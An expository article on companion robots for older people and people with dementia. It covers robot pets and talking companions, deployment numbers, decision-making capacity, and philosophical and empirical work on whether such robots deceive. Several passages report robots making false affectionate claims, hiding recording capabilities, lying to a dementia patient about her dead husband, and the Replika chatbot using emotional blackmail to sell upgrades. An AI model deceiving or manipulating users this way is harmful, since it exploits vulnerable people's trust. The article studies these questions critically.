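# Deception and paternalism by care and companion robots

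## Companion robots and the people they are given to

A companion robot is a machine that keeps a person company. All companion robots are social robots, which are physical machines that interact with people through movement, touch, sound or speech. Some are shaped like animals, such as seals or cats, and move when stroked. These are called robot pets, and they are usually furry and don't speak. Others sit on a kitchen counter and talk. For about twenty years, care homes, hospitals, relatives and government agencies have been giving companion robots to older people, many of whom live alone or have dementia, to ease loneliness and distress. Philosophers and roboticists have argued for about as long over whether this deceives the people it comforts, and who has the right to decide on it.

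### The machines

Paro, a white baby seal, is the best-known robot pet in dementia care. Takanori Shibata, an engineer at the Japanese research institute AIST, began developing animal robots for therapy in 1993, and the seal went on sale in Japan in 2005 in its eighth version, according to *PARO Robots* (2019), a profile on a website of Japan's space agency, JAXA. Paro weighs about as much as a newborn baby and has sensors for light, temperature, sound and touch (Fortune, 2022). It can wag its tail, and its big black eyes follow people's movements (The Star, 2019). Shibata chose a seal partly because few people have handled one, so few can tell what the robot gets wrong. A Paro costs several thousand dollars.

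The Joy for All cats and dogs cost far less and began as toys. The journalist Katie Engelhart (2021) reported in the New Yorker article *What Robots Can—and Can’t—Do for the Old and Lonely* that in 2015 a manager at the toy company Hasbro noticed people buying its mechanical pets, meant for girls aged four to eight, for their grandparents. Hasbro brought in testers in their seventies and eighties and watched them play from behind one-way glass. The testers wanted realism, down to the taper of the cat's whiskers. The manager and his team later bought the brand and founded a company, Ageless Innovation, to sell it. AARP, the American association for older people, gives prices of roughly $100 to $140 for a cat or dog. The cat meows, stretches, nuzzles and vibrates, but does not learn.

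Japanese companies have built more elaborate animals. Groove X's LOVOT has a warm, soft body on wheels, large animated eyes and a wordless voice, and resembles no particular species. It raises its arms to prompt someone to pick it up. Sony's robot dog Aibo stores its owner's face and the layout of its surroundings. ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) reported in November that Aibo is sold out and no longer made, though Sony repairs donated dogs and passes them on to hospitals and other facilities.

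ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, starts conversations without waiting for a command, reminds people about pills and appointments, and suggests exercise. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* likens the robot, which does not look like an animal, to a small table lamp with an eyeless head that lights up and swivels. A separate tablet handles video calls.

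South Korea has favored dolls such as Hyodol, a soft, child-sized companion with a cartoonish voice that is meant to act as a grandchild. The company's head told AFP that Hyodol's makers deliberately gave it a dependent character because many older Koreans spent their lives providing for a family and feel empty once nobody needs them (*In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, The Star, 2026). The doll's phrases include requests for a pat on the head or a share of a snack it cannot eat. Rival products include Chorong, another stuffed doll, and Dasom, a small robot with a screen.

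### From a touch to a response

When someone strokes Paro's back, a sensor under the fur turns the pressure into an electrical signal. Software classifies the signal by strength and duration, which lets it distinguish a stroke from a slap. It combines the result with other readings, such as whether the room is dark or a loud noise has just come from the left, and with a record of what the robot was doing a moment earlier. It then selects a stored movement, such as closing the eyelids or lifting the head. Motors carry out the movement while a speaker plays a cry. This happens quickly enough for the movement to look like a response to the stroke.

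The seal processes words in much the same way. Its microphone picks up a sound, and its software compares it with sounds it has detected often. If a nurse calls the seal Snowy every morning, it will eventually turn its head at the name. The software can do this by matching sounds, without understanding what the word means.

Paro also adjusts to its handlers. According to a promotional sheet from its maker, PARO Robots, the seal becomes more likely to repeat an action if it is stroked afterwards and less likely if it is hit. Through this very simple form of learning by reward, two identical seals come to behave differently over some weeks, and an owner may well read the difference as character. The designers also had to consider which responses to leave out. *Meet Japanese Companies with Quality*, published by Japan's trade promotion body, JETRO, warns that a cry from Paro might make an already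 agitated person with dementia worse.

In the cheap pets the chain is shorter. A hand on the back trips a sensor and the cat purrs.

People readily anthropomorphize robots, which means treating them as if they had human feelings, intentions or thoughts. Here the term also covers treating a robot pet as if it were a living animal. Engelhart describes findings that people grow more attached to a robot when they have to nurture it, and that slightly unpredictable movement makes it seem as if somebody is inside. Designers know this, and ElliQ's lamp head dips, as if in shame, when the software fails to understand a request. Intuition Robotics deliberately gave ElliQ no humanlike face, but one owner, Deanna Dezern, 81, drew a pair of blue eyes with long lashes, taped them on, and found it easier to talk to that way.

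### What a language model changes

ElliQ and Hyodol now use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which write text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece. In an exchange, speech recognition typically first turns the person's words into text. The software then adds instructions about the character the model should play and whatever it has stored about this user. The model generates a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud while the robot's head or lights move in time. A timer or a sensor can also start the exchange, so the robot may speak first.

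Older talking companions worked from a script. In 2021 the Hyodol doll used about 7,000 prepared dialogue scenarios, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Companion Robot Hyodol Caring for Elderly Living Alone*. The current doll combines ChatGPT with scripts that the company's head based on interviews with older people. One of the earliest scripts is a greeting for someone coming home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." Others combine a reminder with an expression of concern. Jung and Kim's *AI Robots and Dolls for Elderly Care* (2026) gives the example "You haven't eaten yet, right? Don't forget your meal!" and suggests that users comply more readily when the reminder sounds affectionate.

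Talking companions differ from robot pets in three ways that matter for the ethics. First, a robot pet's purr only hints at contentment, whereas the doll's greeting is a false statement, since nothing in the doll waited. Second, a toy cat's maker has chosen every response it can give, whereas a company using a language model can steer the replies but cannot read them all in advance. Third, talking companions pass information on. Hyodol users consent beforehand to sharing certain recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain with their welfare workers, and ElliQ's software can alert clinicians when someone's condition seems to be changing.

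The two kinds of machine also tend to reach different people. A separate Fortune article (2022) suggested that robot pets may suit people with cognitive impairments best because they require less of their users. Intuition Robotics sought healthy but isolated people as early testers for ElliQ. This division is becoming less clear, though. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026) reported in September that French hospitals and care homes are now trying out conversational robots with people who have Alzheimer's disease.

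### How many are in use

By May 2021, ageing departments in 21 US states had given out more than 20,000 Joy for All pets, by Engelhart's count. Florida was then the largest buyer, with about 8,500, and New York had given out 2,260. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) still cited the 20,000 figure, which is now badly out of date. By mid-2024 New York alone had given out more than 31,000, according to Herndon's *Paws-itive Companions*.

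Families and care homes also buy robot pets. Ageless Innovation (2022) announced its 500,000th pet in November of that year, and the company put the total above 750,000 in 2025. These are the company's own figures for pets delivered, and they don't show how many still work. Paro is much rarer. Its developer counted just over 6,000 in more than 30 countries in 2019.

Talking companions are less common, but public programmes have begun to pay for them. ElliQ is in thousands of American homes, according to the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB, 2026). In October, UTMB was recruiting people aged 65 and over for an eight-week study of how they use it at home. In March 2026 Washington became the first state to let Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pay for the device. The offer covers people who already receive certain care services at home and who choose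 ElliQ as part of their care plan, according to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026). Pluribus News' *As America’s population ages, states are looking to AI* reported that Wisconsin, Florida and New York supply the device to selected groups.

The number of Hyodol dolls in South Korea rose from about 3,000 in 2021 to about 14,500 in June 2026, again on the company's count. Local governments run most of the schemes. The health ministry is preparing a national one, partly because a presidential committee expects the country to be short of 990,000 care workers by 2043, according to The Korea Herald's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026). Some districts prefer robot animals. South Jeolla Province has given 100 AI robot dogs to older people living alone in the city of Mokpo, according to Kim's *AI robot dogs show clear results in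 easing depression among elderly* (2026).

### Whether Paro is an approved medical device

Paro's developer states that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "certified" the seal in 2009 as a class II device, the middle of three risk classes. JETRO says "registered", which is safer because it claims less. The FDA approves a device after reviewing evidence that it is safe and effective, and mostly does this for the riskiest class. A class II device usually needs only clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and some class II devices are exempt even from that. Registration only puts a company and its products on file.

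AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* (2020), an entry in the government's device database, lists Paro as a biofeedback device for use with dementia and several other conditions. Biofeedback ordinarily means showing patients a reading, such as their heart rate, so that they can learn to control it, which seems an odd fit for a robot seal. The entry marks the premarket submission number as "not available/not released", so it does not show whether the FDA ever reviewed evidence about Paro, let alone approved it as a treatment for dementia. There is no sign that any other robot pet has such approval.

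### Dementia and the capacity to decide

Dementia is a term for several diseases, most commonly Alzheimer's, that damage nerve cells and gradually impair thinking, memory and behaviour. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 55 million people have a diagnosis and that the number may reach 78 million by 2030.

Clinicians usually describe dementia in three stages, though the boundaries are loose. In mild dementia, a person loses track of recent conversations and struggles with bills or appointments but may live alone with some help. In the moderate stage, dressing and washing become difficult, and familiar places can seem strange. Agitation (restlessness, pacing, shouting or aggression) often appears around this time, and care homes hope to calm this symptom with a robot more often than any other. People with severe dementia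 need help with nearly everything and may speak only a few words, though many still respond to touch and tone of voice.

In dementia, short-term memory tends to fail early. The brain stops storing new events reliably, while memories from decades ago last longer, so a person can come to believe they are living in an earlier time. A retired manager may take a care worker for an office assistant, or a widow of ninety may wait for her mother to come home. Such a person may understand an explanation at ten o'clock and have forgotten it by noon, including an explanation of what a robot is.

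Awareness also fluctuates. Tiredness or an infection can make someone far more confused for a day, and many people get worse towards evening. In dementia with Lewy bodies, one of the more common types, alertness can change sharply within hours. A woman who jokes about her mechanical cat one day might worry the next that it hasn't eaten.

For these reasons, a diagnosis cannot establish whether someone is able to make their own choices. Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular choice at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which governs England and Wales, adults are presumed to have capacity until someone shows otherwise. A person has it if they can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate the decision in some way. The decision still stands if the person forgets the whole conversation an hour later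 or chooses unwisely.

Some decisions also require more understanding than others. A man who can no longer follow the sale of his house may still know clearly whether he wants a furry robot on his lap. Agreeing to a doll that records his sleep and mood for a welfare worker is harder, because he has to understand what the doll records and who will see it. A person could have the capacity to decide about the first robot but not the second.

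Defenders of companion robots cite studies that report less agitation, better mood or less loneliness in at least some people given robot pets, and point out that many of them would otherwise be alone. Critics reply that these benefits do not show that the person has been treated honestly. If someone is calmer because they believe the machine is a living animal, or that it loves them, then someone else has arranged or at least tolerated a false belief. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to the illusion even when the owner consents. Critics also object that a relative, a care home or a state agency usually picks the robot, decides what to say about it and judges whether it works. Virginia Kellner, a 92-year-old woman in rural New York, could choose between a cat and a dog before a driver delivered her robot with her lunch, but Engelhart writes that nobody told her the gift was part of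 a statewide programme against loneliness.

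## What counts as deception by a robot

People who agree about what Paro does can still disagree about whether it deceives anyone, because calling a robot deceptive can mean several things. In an early paper, *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh distinguished three meanings: that somebody intends to mislead the user, that the robot's emotions are not real, and that the robot pretends to be a kind of thing it is not. None of these implies the others. For example, a toy company may not want to fool anyone, even though its robotic cat's purr expresses no contentment.

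Whether a robot deceives someone is a separate question from whether the deception is wrong. Most philosophers in this debate accept that some deception is harmless or even kind, although people often use the word as a reproach. Someone could therefore conclude that a robot seal deceives a man with dementia and still think he should have it.

### Whether deception needs an intention

Tom Sorell and Heather Draper set the strictest test for deception. In *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017), they define deception as "the intentional creation of false beliefs" and count a robot as deceptive only if its design misleads people into believing it is a real human or animal. Paro is not deceptive by this standard, because its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet, and it can comfort someone who knows what it is.

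In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue that a robot deceives a person if its appearance and behaviour lead her to believe that it has feelings or cares about her, even if nobody wanted her to believe it. They draw on the philosopher Sissela Bok, who holds that deception, unlike lying, does not require intent. A person who repeats false information in good faith is not lying, but the listener is still deceived. They also cite the peppered moth, whose black form came to dominate in polluted areas because predators find it harder to see, although evolution has no intentions. Their example closest to care homes is the baby doll, which is made for children. Many people with dementia come to believe that their doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and even give up their own bed so that it can sleep.

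The moth supports their case better than the doll does, because its black form spread by fooling predators. The doll misleads by accident, as a coat on a hook can look like an intruder, and people wouldn't normally call that deception. If every false belief that an object causes counts as deception, the word means little more than "mistake". Robot pets seem to fall somewhere between the moth and the doll. Hasbro tested its robot cats on older people. A company that does this and keeps whatever makes them respond as they would to a live animal could create an effective illusion without planning to cause a false belief. But Hasbro's testers wanted realism while knowing that the cat was a toy.

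### Missing capacities and broken expectations

Matthias's *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015) begins with the gap between what a robot can do and what its user thinks it can do. Most users know little about robotics and misjudge the machine. The gap may become so wide that one could accuse the manufacturer of deceiving them, especially with conversational systems for older people, whose users tend to overestimate their abilities. A robot that appears to have mental or emotional capacities it lacks is therefore involved in "a kind of deception", a phrase that Sharkey and Sharkey quote, even if nobody mistakes it for an animal. A man who knows that ElliQ is a machine, but thinks it worries about him when he is out, would count as deceived under Matthias's standard but not under Sorell and Draper's.

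The philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell look at conversation instead. *Robot Betrayal*, by the philosopher John Danaher, explains and builds on their account. Conversations have standing norms, which are shared expectations about what the speakers are doing. People usually expect each other to be truthful, informative and relevant, though politeness may matter more among friends. For Isaac and Bridewell, a speaker deceives by breaking these norms to serve an ulterior aim.

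It follows that a true statement can deceive, for example when someone uses an irrelevant truth as a distraction, and that an evasive answer may be innocent. If a friend asks what you thought of her poem and you reply that she must have put a lot of work into it, you have stayed within the norms of that kind of conversation. On this account, whether the Hyodol doll deceives its owner depends on what kind of conversation they are having. The doll's greeting, that it has waited all day, is false, and it has a purpose, since an attached user is more likely to follow the doll's reminders. The greeting breaks no norm if the owner treats the exchange as play, but it does if she has lost track of the game or never knew there was one.

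Danaher thinks Isaac and Bridewell's focus on speech is too narrow, because a robot can also mislead with its face or movements. He defines robot deception as the use of a signal, such as a sentence or a humanlike cue, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals and serves an ulterior end of the robot or a third party.

A robot can meet the third condition without having secret wishes. Even a simple program has a target output, and with today's companions the aim is usually that of whoever designed or sells them. Danaher compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, the play in which Roxane falls in love with Christian because of letters that Cyrano wrote. He suggests asking whose motives any affectionate robot's signals serve.

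### Danaher's three forms

Danaher then sorts robot deception by what the misleading signal is about.

- In external state deception, the signal concerns the world outside the robot. His example is a diagnostic robot that gives a false impression of someone's health to sell them unnecessary treatment.
- In superficial state deception, the signal suggests a capacity or internal state that the robot lacks. Hyodol asking for a share of a snack belongs here.
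- In hidden state deception, the signal conceals a capacity or internal state that the robot has, such as a working camera.

He thinks external deception matters in practice but is philosophically ordinary, since the rules for people who mislead others about the world should apply to robots too.

Other writers had put the remaining two under one name, dishonest anthropomorphism, which means using humanlike looks or behaviour to give a false impression of what a machine is or does. The standard example comes from *Averting Robot Eyes* (Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues, 2017), an essay on privacy and home robots, in which a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording. The worry is that people respond to a face automatically, and so expect a machine with averted eyes to have stopped looking. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger later developed a taxonomy of dishonest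 anthropomorphism and called for robots that clearly signal what they are doing.

Danaher objects that the same name is used for two different things. A robot with painted eyes and no camera suggests that it can see when it can't, whereas one that looks away while filming may be hiding that it can see. He thinks the second is serious, but that the first is usually not deception.

### Ethical behaviourism

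Many critics find that last claim obviously false. The sociologist Sherry Turkle wrote that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Danaher's reply depends on a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. Under this theory, a robot's outward behaviour is sufficient grounds for ascribing a mental state to it, at least when people are deciding how to treat it.

Danaher's argument starts from the fact that nobody can observe another person's feelings. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she has only his behaviour to go on. Someone might object that a whimpering dog expresses pain and a whimpering robot does not, because the dog is made of living tissue or has a brain. Danaher replies that some people lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave much like anyone else, and we do not dismiss their feelings after seeing a scan. He concludes that if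 behaviour is consistent and complete, facts about what something is made of should not override it, and that a robot that consistently acts as a friend can be a genuine one.

This is a claim about evidence. Danaher does not say that love *is* a pattern of behaviour, and he accepts that people can misread a robot. Painted eyes, for example, are not good evidence that a robot can see, as Deanna Dezern presumably knew when she drew eyes for her ElliQ. Better evidence would be that its gaze follows people around the room or that it can describe their clothes. The evidence has to cover the range of things a seeing or caring creature does, and it has to be consistent. A robot that is affectionate one day and acts against its owner's interests the next may be a false friend.

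Paro has few behaviours against which to check a belief about it. Sharkey and Wood's *The Paro seal robot* lists an appealing face, seal-like cries and a response to stroking or hitting. Paro also recognises its name and repeats whatever got it stroked. An observer could fairly say that Paro responds to touch, and perhaps that it behaves as if it prefers stroking to slapping. But it does not seek people out or help a person in distress. Danaher argues that if a robot shows some signs of affection but not all, its affection is incomplete rather than false. That argument might justify a modest belief about Paro, but not the belief that it loves someone, still less that it is a living seal, because most of the support for those beliefs comes from its fur and face.

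The test also requires time and memory. Someone who watches Paro for a month will see it stop moving when a nurse switches it off, which no live animal does. A person who forgets the morning by noon cannot collect and compare such observations. So even if Danaher is right about what an attentive observer may conclude, his theory does little to justify the beliefs of many people who are given a Paro.

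Once someone knows that a talking companion doll such as Hyodol greets her at the door from a script, the greeting is poor evidence that the doll missed her. The script already explains the words, so this conclusion doesn't depend on a prejudice in favor of biology. A language model can keep up affectionate talk far more consistently than a script, but it learned to do so from text that people wrote, so its consistency may not be much evidence of feeling either. People with little brain tissue who say they are in pain are a different case, because nobody has an explanation for their reports that competes with their being in pain.

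### Emotional cues without false beliefs

Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel deny that the robot needs a matching inner state. In Danaher's summary of their account, emotions are ways for two parties to coordinate their behaviour. When someone smiles at a baby and the baby smiles back, neither has to work out a theory of the other's mind. A robot's cues can trigger the same kind of immediate response, so they write that "Applied anthropomorphism does not require any false beliefs". They judge whether a cue is genuine by how well it helps the two parties coordinate. Danaher agrees with them about Turkle but rejects this test of genuineness, because he thinks that ascribing a feeling to a robot can be correct or incorrect, however useful it is.

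Damiano and Dumouchel's point seems right but incomplete. Many people flinch at films, and stroking a warm, purring robot may relax someone who knows that it runs on batteries. So a smile at Paro doesn't show whether the person has been fooled. A woman who worries that her mechanical cat hasn't eaten, however, has a false belief about it.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, would rather drop the vocabulary of illusion and reality. He begins with the designer Bruce Tognazzini's comparison of software designers to stage magicians. Tognazzini argued that a magician is honest so long as the audience knows, outside the theatre, that nothing supernatural happened. Coeckelbergh thinks this makes the audience too passive. In his account, the designer, the user and the machine perform together and jointly produce the companionship. The user experiences a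 single interaction, rather than a real robot and a fake friend side by side. He therefore asks what is going on in the performance and whether it is good for the people involved.

This describes Dezern well, since she made part of the performance herself with a pair of paper eyes. It works less well for someone who does not know there is a performance. A resident who wakes to find a robot seal on her lap has not chosen to take part, unlike the audience at a magic show. Sharkey and Sharkey similarly say that an audience with some knowledge of robotics can enjoy the trick, while older people with cognitive limitations may not recognize it as one. Coeckelbergh acknowledges that some people have more power than others to stage these performances, and he leaves open whether "deception" is still a useful word for criticizing design.

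### Hidden capacities as betrayal

For Danaher, a concealed camera in a companion robot is worse than ordinary covert recording, because it is a form of betrayal. He takes his account of betrayal from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thin relations, such as a purchase, with thick ones, such as friendship. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People in a thick relation share a history and a sense of belonging, and they owe each other loyalty.
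2. Betrayal gives someone good reason to rethink what such a relation meant, typically because the other party has been dealing with a third party behind their back.
3. Companies market companion robots for the role of friend or carer, and by sharing someone's daily life a robot can come to have a thick relation with them.
4. A robot that hides a capacity and uses it against that person's interests undermines the relation.

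He concludes that hidden state deception by such a robot is a betrayal, and that a company cannot excuse it as easily as a breach of contract.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Margalit suggests at one point that only humans can have thick relations, and anyone who thinks that a robot's friendship is fake will agree. Danaher accepts that his case against hidden cameras therefore works only for people who grant that a robot's outward friendliness can be genuine. A critic who simply objects to the recording would have to concede a lot to make this argument.

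Danaher mentions a less demanding route but finds it too narrow. Some professionals, such as lawyers, already owe their clients a legal duty of loyalty, and the law could extend that duty to companies that run companion robots. An owner would then have a claim against the company, and no one would have to decide whether the robot was her friend. The duty would also fall on a party that can be sued.

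Recording alone does not amount to hidden state deception. Users of the Hyodol doll agree beforehand to share certain recordings with welfare workers, so the doll conceals nothing from a user who understands and remembers the agreement. It is less clear whether the doll deceives a user who has forgotten it. The doll gives no false signal by sitting there, but its childlike appearance gives little hint that it shares recordings with anyone.

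### Five cases compared

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to the same examples. Several entries in the table extend a definition to a robot that its author did not discuss.

| Definition | A plush seal | Paro, introduced as a robot | Paro, passed off as a live seal | A companion that says it is hungry | A robot that averts its eyes while its camera records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
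| Sorell and Draper | No | No | Yes, by the person who passes it off | No, unless the aim is to make it seem alive | No |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Yes, if someone takes it for alive | Yes, if the user still thinks it has feelings | Yes, if the user believes it | Yes, if the user believes it | Yes, if the user thinks it has stopped watching |
| Matthias | No, it does nothing to suggest a capacity | Yes, it still acts content | Yes | Yes | No, the capacity is real |
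| Isaac and Bridewell | No, it does not speak | No, the introduction is true | Yes, by the person who says so | Yes, unless both treat it as play | Only if a glance counts as speech |
| Danaher | No, it is not a robot | No, if its behaviour is consistent | Yes, by the person who says so | Yes, if it never eats or otherwise acts hungry | Yes |
| Coeckelbergh | Make-believe | A performance the user knows about | A performance the user does not know about | A performance that succeeds with some users | Two performances in conflict, one for the user and one for whoever wants the data |

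Anyone who uses the word "deception" would apply it to passing Paro off as a live seal, though a person does the deceiving there. Two of the definitions can miss a robot that hides what it can do, as in the case of the averted eyes. Sorell and Draper ask whether people take the robot for a living thing, and Matthias asks whether it seems to have abilities it lacks. Sorell and Draper could cover this case with their broader phrase about intentionally created false beliefs, but then the hungry companion might count as deception too.

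Accounts of robot deception differ most on whether it is deceptive to give someone Paro, the robotic seal, after telling them it is a robot. For Sharkey and Sharkey, the answer depends on what the user comes to believe, which philosophical argument alone cannot settle.

### How people judge the three forms

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, tested whether members of the public draw the same distinctions as Danaher. They recruited 507 adults online and gave each person one of three short stories. After excluding incomplete or irrelevant responses, they analysed answers from 498 people, whose average age was 37.

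In the story about external state deception, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, asks a care robot when her husband will be home. The robot tells her he will be home soon, although he died about three years ago. In the hidden state story, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental records video without the guest's knowledge. In the superficial state story, a robot working in a home goods shop carries a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow, and a concerned colleague asks another worker to take over.

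| Form of deception | Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Said the robot was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| External state (Maria's husband) | 62.4 | +22.7 | 93 of 169 |
| Hidden state (secret video) | 78.3 | −74.6 | 117 of 161 |
| Superficial state (sore robot) | 60.4 | −39.3 | 92 of 166 |

Readers found the lie to Maria and the robot's complaint about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. Most people evidently do not equate being deceptive with being wrong. When asked how they would justify the lie, 58% of the people who read Maria's story gave a reason the researchers had expected, mainly preventing harm or sparing her feelings. Only about a quarter gave an expected reason for either of the other stories, and 58 people said that nothing could justify the secret recording.

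Readers of the three stories also assigned responsibility differently. Four in five readers of the hidden camera story named somebody besides the robot as deceptive, usually the owner of the property. In each of the other two groups, roughly three-quarters named nobody else, although somebody presumably wrote the robot's lines about sore muscles.

Thirty-eight people answered "not sure" about the complaint, 38 about the lie and 32 about the camera. Rosero and colleagues had expected more people to be unsure about the complaint, the superficial case, because philosophers argue about it so much.

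These results don't support a ranking of Danaher's categories. Each category appears in just one story, as the researchers acknowledge, and the stories differ in who benefits and who bears the burden. The lie spares Maria pain, whereas the complaint leaves another worker carrying the couch. A robot seal that seems to enjoy being stroked burdens no one in this way, and readers might have approved of it. Opinions about lying to Maria also varied widely (the standard deviation was 59 points), so a sizeable minority must have disapproved. The results also don't show how people with dementia would judge the robots they live with.

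### Humanlike design as a dark pattern

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani go further than Danaher's critics in their 2026 workshop paper, *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, and treat humanlike design itself as a possible dark pattern. A dark pattern is a design feature that exploits people's mental habits to push them into things they do not want, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. They argue that a machine exploits the habit of anthropomorphizing when it presents itself as humanlike, as an agent with its own aims, or as a self with feelings.

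One proposal sorts machines into four levels by the human qualities they claim or imply. A machine at level 0 claims none. At level 1 it has humanlike features but reminds people that it is a machine. At level 2 it implies that it has intentions, like an exercise coach that says "I believe in you!", and at level 3 it claims emotions or a lasting self. A robot vacuum cleaner is normally at level 0. If it says that it loves to vacuum, it moves to level 3, but if it adds that it is only a robot and cannot love anything, it moves down to level 1.

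Babel and colleagues want level 1 to be the norm and would allow level 3 only in rare emergencies, such as keeping someone from suicide until human help arrives. They also want explicit consent at every level, obtained through a proper conversation about the risks rather than a clause in a user agreement. Hyodol's greeting would be level 3 without an emergency to justify it.

Babel and colleagues' scheme works better for talking machines than for robot pets. Paro would seem to belong at level 0 because it is shaped like an animal and doesn't resemble a human. But they also count conveying emotion through movement as a claim to humanlikeness, even in a silent machine, and they place emotion at level 3. Paro could therefore go at either end of the scale. They are also unclear about intention, because they define deception as a deliberate act but include designers who mislead people unintentionally.

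It is also doubtful that every case is a dark pattern in the usual sense. The term fits Replika, a companion chatbot that has used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and sell them upgrades. But a robot that purrs to keep someone company for an afternoon may not push them into anything they would refuse.

### When deception is wrong

Sorell and Draper condemn deception by a robot only when the deceiver manipulates someone for the deceiver's own benefit. Sharkey and Sharkey would judge it by its likely effects on individuals and society, regardless of intent. Suppose a company makes a robot sincerely hoping to relieve loneliness, but a family visits their mother less because they think the robot gives her enough company. Sorell and Draper would find no wrongful deception there, while Sharkey and Sharkey would count the lost visits as a harm of the deception. They would also count it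 as a harm when people trust a robot's advice, or let it make decisions, because it seems to understand more than it does.

Isaac and Bridewell permit deception that serves a greater good. Matthias thinks that deceiving someone may sometimes be the better course, and sets conditions based on trust and autonomy. Sparrow, at the other extreme, thinks that people who imagine a relationship with a robot fail in their duty to see the world as it is, so he would object even if such relationships made everyone happier.

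Official guidance has not clearly separated exploitation from lack of transparency. The fourth of the British *Principles of Robotics* (2016), which came out of a retreat sponsored by two research councils, states that robots should not be "designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that their machine nature should be transparent. Paro probably complies if the principle is mainly about exploitation, because its designers meant to help. But it may not comply if transparency is a separate requirement, since residents regularly take the robot seal for a live animal. *Robots are not just tools* (Prescott, 2017) adds that people will treat robots as more than tools however transparent their machine nature is.

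## What people with dementia take the robot to be, and what telling them changes

The main evidence on what people with dementia take their robots to be comes from a 2025 scoping review by Wang and colleagues, revised in March 2026. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied, without combining the results into one estimate. This one covers 26 studies, 558 people with dementia and 21 robots, including Paro, the Joy for All pets and talking humanoids such as Nao and Pepper. In 21 of the studies, people played with the robot as they liked. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which features of a robot might mislead someone with dementia, and which responses might show that the person had been misled.

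### Features that suggest life

The researchers sorted the robots' features into four groups, three of which may make a robot seem alive. The first imitates a working body. Some robots have a heartbeat or blink, and Nao's programmers made it sway slightly when silent so that it would seem to breathe. The second suggests that the robot wants company, as when a Joy for All cat rolls onto its back or Nao asks people how they feel. The third makes the robot resemble a familiar creature, through fur, a meow or a baby's cry. The fourth, which includes hard plastic, stiff movement and the look of a plush toy, may instead remind people that they are holding a machine.

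Wang and colleagues could not establish that any one of these cues causes a false belief. The cues appear together, so when someone takes a Joy for All cat for a real one, researchers cannot separate the effect of the fur from that of the purr in these studies. Wang and colleagues suspect that people are persuaded by the combination, and perhaps also by memories that come back when they hold an object the size and weight of a pet. They call for experiments that change one cue at a time.

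They also suggest that designers could deliberately leave some machine-like features visible to counter the illusion. Unlike an explanation, a plastic ear is always there and doesn't have to be remembered. But several people in the reviewed studies explained such features as if the robot were an animal. One person felt the hard body under a Joy for All cat's fur and concluded that it must be injured. Another asked whether the cat was hurt because she had never seen it jump or walk. Someone thought that Miro, an animal-shaped robot, might be sick when it was off. *Robotic misinformation in dementia care* (Persson, Thunman and colleagues, 2024) describes Viviane, a resident of a Swedish care home, who praised her robot cat for being so calm that it didn't move at all. A person who already believes the robot is a cat can find an animal explanation for almost any flaw, so machine-like features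 may do less to dispel the illusion for her than for a visitor.

### Six kinds of response

Wang and colleagues found six recurring patterns in how people responded.

| Pattern | Example from the reviewed studies |
|---|---|
| Giving the robot a living body | A resident called a motionless toy dog "dead, poor old sod" |
| Giving it an age or a sex | Someone guessed that Pepper was eleven or twelve years old |
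| Giving it a mind | A man named Max took Paro's cooing and gaze to mean that it liked him |
| Giving it a social role | A participant treated Telenoid, a robot that a person operates remotely, as a student and took books off the shelf to discuss with it |
| Looking after it | A woman on a puréed diet enjoyed feeding a robot cat |
| Wavering over what it is | A participant took a robot cat for a machine on some days and a real cat on others |

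Most of these examples are weak evidence of deception. People without dementia also give robots names, ages and moods, and they aren't deceived. Wang and colleagues make this point and warn against reading a false belief into every affectionate remark. Some of the examples are harder to explain this way. When Hiro, a baby-like robot, began to cry, a woman with severe dementia repeatedly touched its crotch and tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Another person said, with concern, that she couldn't breastfeed him.

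### Beliefs that come and go

The sixth pattern makes it hardest to give a simple answer to whether residents are fooled. The participant whose view of the robot cat changed from day to day was more inclined to think it was real when it purred and seemed to breathe. Carers in another study reported that most residents understood that their robot pet was not a real animal, but that many changed their minds when it moved. The same person can therefore understand what the robot is and be mistaken about it a few hours later, without anyone having told her anything in between.

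People can also hold both views at once, or at least talk as if they do. One person sang to Paro, asked if it was a friendly little seal and told it "I love you", but also said, "I am scratching his tummy. There are his batteries. He's not dead yet." Some people with mild dementia chose to treat Paro as a real seal although they knew it was a robot. Someone else, apparently aware that a Joy for All cat was a robot, joked, "the poor cat has got two broken legs. Good job it's not real!"

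A count of residents who "believe" would therefore depend on when the researcher asked, what the robot had just done, and who was there. In 20 of the 22 studies that mention whether a carer, researcher or student helped with the session, someone did. A resident who barks back at a robot dog may be doing it mainly to make the others laugh.

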